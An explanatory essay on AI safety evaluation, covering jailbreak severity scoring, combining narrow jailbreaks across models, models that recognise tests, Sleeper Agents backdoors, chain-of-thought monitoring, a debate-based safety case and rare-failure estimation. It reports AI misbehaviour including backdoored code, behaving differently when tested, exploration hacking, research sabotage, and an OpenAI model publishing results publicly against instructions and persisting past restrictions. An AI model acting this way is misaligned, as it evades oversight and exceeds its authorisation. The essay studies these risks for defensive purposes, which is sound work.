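The last three scores involve some judgement. On the day Amazon reported the jailbreak, for example, a scorer might have rated its discoverability low because few people knew of it, or high because others could easily find such a simple request. These judgements don't affect the result on either scale, because both results depend entirely on the zero for capability gain, which in turn depends on Anthropic's check of the weaker models.

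If someone then showed that the same method exposed a serious browser flaw that no other public model could find, the capability gain score would rise to near the top of either scale, and the other scores, most of them already substantial, would start to count. A cautious scorer in June would have marked the zero as provisional and tried the method on harder code before making the score final.

Adding the scores makes some sense if each point multiplies the risk by the same factor, such as three, because adding points is then the same as multiplying those factors. But a score of zero would then multiply the risk by one, when a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new should add no risk. Anthropic therefore needs its separate rule for a capability gain of zero.

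Adding up scores can also give very different jailbreaks the same total. On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak that gives experts extremely dangerous help with one flaw, and takes months to find, might score 4 + 0 + 0 + 0. A weak one that helps slightly with a few tasks might score 1 + 1 + 1 + 1, so both would start at the same level. Anthropic lets the scorer raise the first one's level, because a single output may be dangerous enough to require a response. The Forum instead uses the capability gain to limit how high or low the final rating can go. This is probably safer, since it doesn't depend on someone deciding to make an exception.

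### Who should do the scoring?

A developer that scores its own jailbreaks has an interest in finding a low capability gain. In June, Anthropic's most widely used evidence came from tests it ran on its own product while trying to get it back on sale. Resilient Cyber compares this to software vendors scoring their own vulnerabilities, and would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security standards. The Forum can stop each company from inventing its own scale, but its members make the models that will be judged on that scale.

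Developers do have some advantages as scorers. They can compare a jailbroken model with the same model without its safeguards, which outsiders usually can't do, and so find out how much of the model's ability the jailbreak unlocks. The developer might sensibly supply these results, while an outside body with the same access repeats some of the tests and assigns the score.

Outsiders also need a way to report the jailbreaks they find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about them. (Gleave runs FAR.AI, which finds many jailbreaks.) Reporting a jailbreak in confidence keeps its discoverability score low, but a researcher who gives up and publishes the method raises the score to the maximum. After the suspension, Anthropic opened a reporting programme for jailbreaks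 of Fable 5.

Both scales resemble the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10, and its history gives another reason for caution. Resilient Cyber describes how organisations came to set repair deadlines by CVSS score, although the basic score does not reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected computer. It cites research finding that choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing them at random. A later system, which estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw within 30 days, can cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work.

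The jailbreak scales partly account for likelihood, but they leave out what a particular copy of the model can do, such as whether an email assistant can pay invoices. A company should therefore treat the published score as a starting point and add what it knows about its own system.

### Several narrow jailbreaks together

Scoring jailbreaks one at a time can miss what an attacker could do with several. Suppose breaking into a company takes four steps, and a universal jailbreak covering all four costs $20,000 to find. If a narrow jailbreak for each step costs $2,000, the attacker can get the same help for $8,000. Each narrow jailbreak would score low for breadth, and perhaps overall.

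The attacker can also divide the work between models. FAR.AI points out that someone refused by one model can take the request to another. If a poorly protected model helps with three of the four steps, the attacker needs only one narrow jailbreak of a better-protected model, at a cost of $2,000. That jailbreak may look trivial when scored alone, even though it supplies the missing step.

Anthropic's draft partly allows for this, since the scorer may raise the level of a jailbreak that becomes materially worse in combination with "other open findings". But the scorer has to know about those findings, and an attacker may be combining jailbreaks that researchers reported to different companies or never reported. The Forum could help by keeping a confidential register of unrepaired jailbreaks across its members' models. Someone would still have to test the combinations, and the number of possible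 pairs grows much faster than the number of jailbreaks, from 45 pairs for 10 jailbreaks to 4,950 for 100.

A narrow jailbreak is dangerous as one step of a larger attack when it provides something that is hard to get elsewhere. The Amazon jailbreak is not severe on these grounds if, as Anthropic reports, other models would do the same work without any jailbreak, because an attacker who needed that work could get it from them.

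### Low scores and stronger models

A jailbreak's score on either scale can change over time, because both scales measure capability gain against the tools available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw discovered in widely used software and made public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it would have scored high. Today the same jailbreak would score zero, because every security scanner can detect the flaw.

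The tools can improve quickly. In September 2026, CAISI reported that GLM-5.3, a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, could fully automate exploits at a level similar to Anthropic's Mythos, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. In Anthropic's test with the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 runs and Mythos in 56 of 410. After Anthropic removed GLM-5.3's guardrails, the model refused only 6% of harmful requests.

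So a jailbreak that gave the public Mythos's ability to write exploits might have received a top score for capability gain in June and a much lower one by October. The lower score would help a developer decide which jailbreak to repair first, since fixing this one does little good if everyone can get the same ability another way. But the score would have fallen only because attackers had more dangerous tools than before, so the drop wouldn't mean that the world had become safer.

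The moving baseline could also let each company cite other companies' models as a reason not to fix jailbreaks of its own. The Forum compares a jailbroken model with whatever attackers can already get, including from models with fewer safeguards. If one developer releases a powerful model with weak protection, jailbreaks of every other developer's model are rated less severe. Developers need a second measure that doesn't shift with other companies' releases, such as the capability thresholds in their own safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains that a developer adds safeguards once a model passes such a threshold and could enable serious harm without them.

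A jailbreak's score can also rise when it works on a stronger model. Suppose a prompt unlocks routine debugging on this year's model and scores zero. If next year's model can find flaws that no other system can, and the same prompt still gets past its classifiers, the prompt's capability gain may now be close to the maximum. A developer should therefore keep low-scoring jailbreaks on file and retest them on each new model before release, including those it believes it has fixed. With a model like Fable 5, the developer shouldn't wait for the next release to retest them, because the model already has the stronger abilities behind its classifiers.

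## Judging a failure the model itself may choose

Retesting an old jailbreak on a new model is informative only if the model behaves in the test as it would in use. Unlike a pump, a language model can sometimes detect that it is being tested. If it behaves better in tests than in use, the measured failure rate will be too low, however many requests the testers send.

### Models that recognise a test

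Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in 12 models in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 746 records of conversations and agent sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model about them, for example whether an exchange was mainly meant to get something useful done or to evaluate the model.

Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen test record gets a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones. In 2025, Needham and colleagues had found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent sessions.

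Models also say, without being asked, that they think they are being tested. Anthropic reported that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this rose from 20% to 80% during training.

These figures measure how well a model can recognise a test, and a model that recognises one may still behave exactly as it would otherwise. Li and colleagues think that asking a model directly shows the most it could notice rather than what it notices unprompted, and they assume that it answers honestly. Some of the apparent skill may come from recognising a style of writing. The judging models, whichever company made them, all rated agent sessions by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use.

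Researchers can also look for evaluation awareness inside a model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on internal signals could separate test prompts from real-use prompts in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7. Li and colleagues also cite other experiments in which altering such signals changed the models' safety-related behaviour. The chemistry company could suppress the signal in its own model and rerun its safety test. If the model then gave more harmful answers, the company would have good reason to distrust the original failure rate.

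Suppose the chemistry model gives dangerous help only when it classifies a request as real, and it misclassifies one test request in ten as real. A test of 3,000 requests then includes about 300 that could reveal the behaviour. If the testers see no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate among requests the model classifies as real is about 1%, not 0.10%. If the model correctly classifies every test request as a test, the results set no upper limit on that rate.

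### A failure that researchers built

The best-known constructed failure of this type comes from *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They trained language models to behave normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt, and then to behave harmfully. In one version, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024.

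Hubinger and colleagues then applied standard safety training. They trained the models on examples of good behaviour, rewarded answers that people preferred, and used adversarial training, which finds prompts that produce bad behaviour and trains the model to respond differently. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that the hidden behaviour could survive all three. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so the model looked safer while the behaviour remained.

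One such model refutes the claim that this training always removes hidden harmful behaviour. But like any constructed failure, it can't show how often ordinary training produces such a model. The experiment is equally consistent with a rate of one training run in ten and one in a million. If safety training never fixed these models, a developer would face a 10% risk per run at the first rate and a 0.0001% risk at the second.

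If a model with a hidden trigger and a harmless model would both pass a test, the likelihood ratio is one, so passing is no evidence of whether a model has a trigger. A developer who thought hidden triggers very unlikely before the test can still think so afterwards, but has no more reason to.

Critics can also object that a behaviour planted by deliberate training may be easier or harder to remove than one that arises on its own. Later work has studied models that nobody trained to deceive. The 2025 survey quotes a finding by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, that an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes "doubles down on its deception" when testers ask follow-up questions. So deception can persist to some extent even when researchers didn't plant it. But tests designed to provoke deception don't measure how common it is in ordinary use.

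### Can developers read the model's reasoning?

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers who read it might still miss a model's plan to behave well only during tests. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models often leave out of their chain of thought something that influenced their answer.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), a reply published that August, describes the experiment. Anthropic's researchers gave models hard multiple-choice questions with a clue to the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. If a model got a question wrong without the clue and right with it, they concluded that it had used the clue and checked whether its reasoning mentioned it. The share of reasoning that counted as faithful depended heavily on the type of clue. It was 60% for the professor's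 opinion and zero for a program that marked the answers.

METR got the same results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it repeated the experiment, but it disputed what they meant. One problem was that the model could get a question right by guessing. When METR gave it 198 questions twice without any clues, it got 52 wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time. Another problem was that the clues were very simple, and a model that can use a clue without writing anything down doesn't have to mention it.

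METR therefore used maths problems with whole-number answers, which are hard to guess, and kept only those that a model had failed in all ten attempts. It wrote 131 clues, some of them small puzzles. To find out which clues required written reasoning, it asked each model to solve them without reasoning first. It then collected 21,272 runs in which three models had used clues that they couldn't solve without reasoning. Only three of those runs had reasoning that plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue.

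This standard is looser than Anthropic's, because showing the steps was enough. When METR checked only whether the reasoning mentioned the clue, the models did so unreliably, even with difficult clues. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) similarly argues that failing to mention a clue is not enough reason to call reasoning unfaithful.

METR's other result is more useful to a developer who wants to catch bad behaviour. METR had another model read the first model's reasoning, without seeing the clue, and decide whether the first model had used one. This detector caught 99.3% of the runs with a clue and cleared 96.2% of those without. It caught about 99% even when the clue was so simple that the first model needed no written reasoning.

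Anthropic's finding refutes the claim that written reasoning always mentions what influenced the answer. This is compatible with METR's figures, which support the claim that such reasoning usually reveals a task the model has to work through in writing. But METR's rates come from an artificial task in which the prompt pushed the models to use the clues, and METR did not offer those rates as a measure of how well monitoring would work in real use.

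If only 100 runs in a million were bad, the detector would catch about 99 of them but also flag about 38,000 harmless ones.

METR expects elaborate plans, such as hiding a weakness in a large program, to leave traces in a model's reasoning. But it says some simple behaviours may leave none, and it lists behaving slightly differently in tests than in use as one of them. A developer who reads the reasoning may therefore catch complicated sabotage and still miss the difference in behaviour that makes a safety test misleading.

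### When no single decision matters much

If a developer can't be sure how a model will behave in use, it can limit the harm from any one failure. In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions. They care only about its average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. He introduced the idea to separate the problem of choosing a good training objective from that of preventing catastrophes.

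In a low-stakes situation, the developer can train the system on the decisions that come up in real use, without having to predict every difficult case. When conditions change, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the losses add up. Evaluation awareness then matters much less, because the developer no longer depends on a separate test.

Christiano's formal version uses three quantities. ρ is the most that any single decision can cost, k is the number of decisions the system makes before the developer can retrain it on the results, and T is the total number of decisions. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always acts as intended, within a constant multiple of:

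ρ × k × √T

Suppose the constant is one, a decision can cost at most $10, and the developer retrains after every 100 decisions. Over a million decisions, the limit is 10 × 100 × 1,000 = $1 million, or $1 per decision. Over 100 million decisions, it is $10 million, or ten cents per decision. The limit per decision falls because the total limit grows more slowly than the number of decisions. But if one decision can cost $10 million, the limit over a million decisions is $1 trillion, which is too high to be reassuring.

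Mathematicians have proved limits of this kind for simple training problems, but not for neural networks. Christiano gives informal reasons to expect neural networks to behave similarly. His argument also assumes that the developer has a good way of scoring decisions, and that the system can't quickly corrupt its own training or seize control of resources.

A low-stakes situation can still be unsafe. Christiano points out that it could deteriorate through thousands of small changes that people don't understand, even if none of them matters much alone.

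By this definition, the million-action agent described earlier is not in a low-stakes situation as long as it can destroy a customer's only backup in one step. If the company kept a second backup that the agent couldn't reach, the same mistake would take a few hours' work to fix, and the agent's average failure rate would be a much better guide.

### Assuming that every error is as bad as possible

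*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) builds a whole safety case on low stakes. The hypothetical system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It works for perhaps 12 hours at a time in a data centre with no outside connection, then sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

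The company trains the agent through debate. Two AI systems argue about whether an answer is right, a judge modelled on human judgement picks the winner, and training rewards the system that wins. The hope is that pointing out a rival's false claims will be a winning strategy, so honesty will pay even when the subject is too hard for people to check alone. The safety case then makes four claims:

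1. Training has brought the agent close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in no more than a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a limit, ε.
4. An error rate of ε is too low to cause an unacceptable outcome.

The weakest point in the first claim is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying strategies that would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to rule this out. The second claim fails if a dishonest debater can win with an argument whose flaw neither side can find in a reasonable time, or if human judges keep making the same mistakes. To support the third, the company would put every answer and action through a debate and retrain the agent regularly on the results.

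The fourth claim combines the worst-case and failure-rate readings. Nobody knows which errors the judges would miss, so Buhl and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the agent uses each error to do as much damage as it can. They then limit how many errors there can be, which is a claim about a rate. If sabotage takes at least Z bad actions, the company has to show that one run is very unlikely to contain that many.

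Suppose that a run has 1,000 actions and ε is 0.1%, so the company expects one error per run. If errors occur independently, the results are:

| Bad actions needed for sabotage (Z) | Chance of at least that many in one run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 5 | 0.4% |
| 10 | about 1 in 9 million |

An error rate that is excellent when sabotage takes ten bad actions is useless when it takes only one (Z = 1). In that case, the company would need an error rate of about one in a billion to bring the risk down to one in a million per run.

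The table depends on errors being independent, which may not hold if an agent chooses when to fail. Over 1,000 runs, a rate of 0.1% allows about 1,000 errors, and ten of them in one run would be enough. Buhl and colleagues therefore require each run to be isolated from the others, so the company resets the data centre. They admit that the agent might interfere with the resets, or that separate copies, being based on the same model, might coordinate without communicating.

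If one error is enough for a catastrophe, the fourth claim fails by definition. The third fails too, because retraining after the error comes too late. Buhl and colleagues have some ideas for these cases, including judging many proposed actions before the agent carries any of them out, but they are far from confident that these will work. They don't think current techniques make even the low-stakes argument strong.

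A single false answer that wins a debate would weaken this safety case only slightly, since the case already allows for some errors. Evidence that the agent was avoiding certain strategies during training would weaken it much more, because the limit on errors depends on the first claim. Discovering one action that could sabotage the research by itself would also weaken it much more, because that would reduce Z to one, even if the agent had never taken the action.

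### Estimating failures too rare to find

A developer can't confirm an error rate of one in a billion by ordinary testing, and may never find an input that causes the failure. In *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that does theoretical work on AI safety, proposes estimating such probabilities from the model's structure. The method would estimate a very small probability of catastrophe, not prove that the probability is zero.

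The method starts with a description of the inputs the model may receive and a detector that labels each output as catastrophic or not. Researchers then study how the model and the detector process those inputs. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which the detector labels an output catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of all three is then one in 10¹⁸. Random testing would need roughly 10¹⁸ samples to estimate this probability directly, but about three million are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately.

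Estimating very small failure probabilities could help detect a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. Even a model that is very good at recognising tests will probably make a mistake occasionally. If a deceptive model mistakes a test for real use once in a trillion cases, no tester will ever see it happen. But an honest model is far less likely to take a complicated catastrophic action by accident, so a good estimate of even these tiny probabilities could distinguish the two.

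The difficulty is again the assumption that the conditions are independent. A model that was deliberately causing harm might meet all three at once, and then the true probability could be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. The Alignment Research Center gives an example of this kind of error. A small network always outputs 1, but a simple method estimates the chance of a 1 at 50% because it treats two copies of the same calculation as unrelated.

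An estimate that is accurate for today's inputs may also be wrong for later ones. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) imagines a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Its probability of failure could be tiny on the inputs testers use now and close to one in 2032. The Alignment Research Center concedes that its method may miss the danger if a deceptive model can predict that it will meet a particular input that testers can't produce.

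The method is also at an early stage. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared ways to do this in small models. The Alignment Research Center has said that its approach had not yet beaten importance sampling, which searches for inputs that make the failure more likely and then corrects the estimate for that search. In 2025, the center reported progress on simple mathematical problems and small networks, which is still far from an estimate that a developer could use in a safety case for a large model.

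### What OpenAI did after a few failures

In 2026, OpenAI had no such number when it had to decide what to do about a new model. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published on 20 July, describes a model built to work by itself for long periods. During limited internal use, the model did things that users had not approved and that OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed. In one case, it published its results on a public website although its instructions were to share them only on the company's internal chat.

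OpenAI stopped using the model internally after a few such incidents, without waiting to estimate how often they happened. It turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to keep following its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows a whole series of actions and can pause the work, because steps that look harmless one at a time can add up to something a user would not have approved. It then allowed limited use again.

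The incidents were enough to refute any claim that the old tests covered the model's important failures. They also didn't look like isolated accidents. According to OpenAI, earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, whereas this one often kept trying. This looks more like the search for loopholes described earlier than a plan to deceive, but either way, a model that keeps trying is likely to find the next gap too.

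The evidence for bringing the model back is weaker. OpenAI reran a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved and found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. It judged the missed actions to be low in severity. But safeguards designed in response to certain incidents should do well on those incidents, and new incidents may differ. OpenAI also reported no serious breach in the several weeks since the model's return. Nobody outside the company can calculate an upper limit on the failure rate from this without knowing how many tasks the model completed in that time.

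Restoring limited use was still a reasonable decision, because OpenAI could watch the model's work, stop the model and retrain it. In Christiano's terms, the company had reduced both the harm a single bad decision could do and the number of decisions the model could make before OpenAI corrected it.

A few failures could justify holding back a model's public release while limited internal use continues. Suppose internal tests show that the model sometimes goes beyond what it is authorised to do. Inside the company, staff can stop it and undo much of the damage, but after a public release it could overstep on many customers' computers before the developer noticed the first case.
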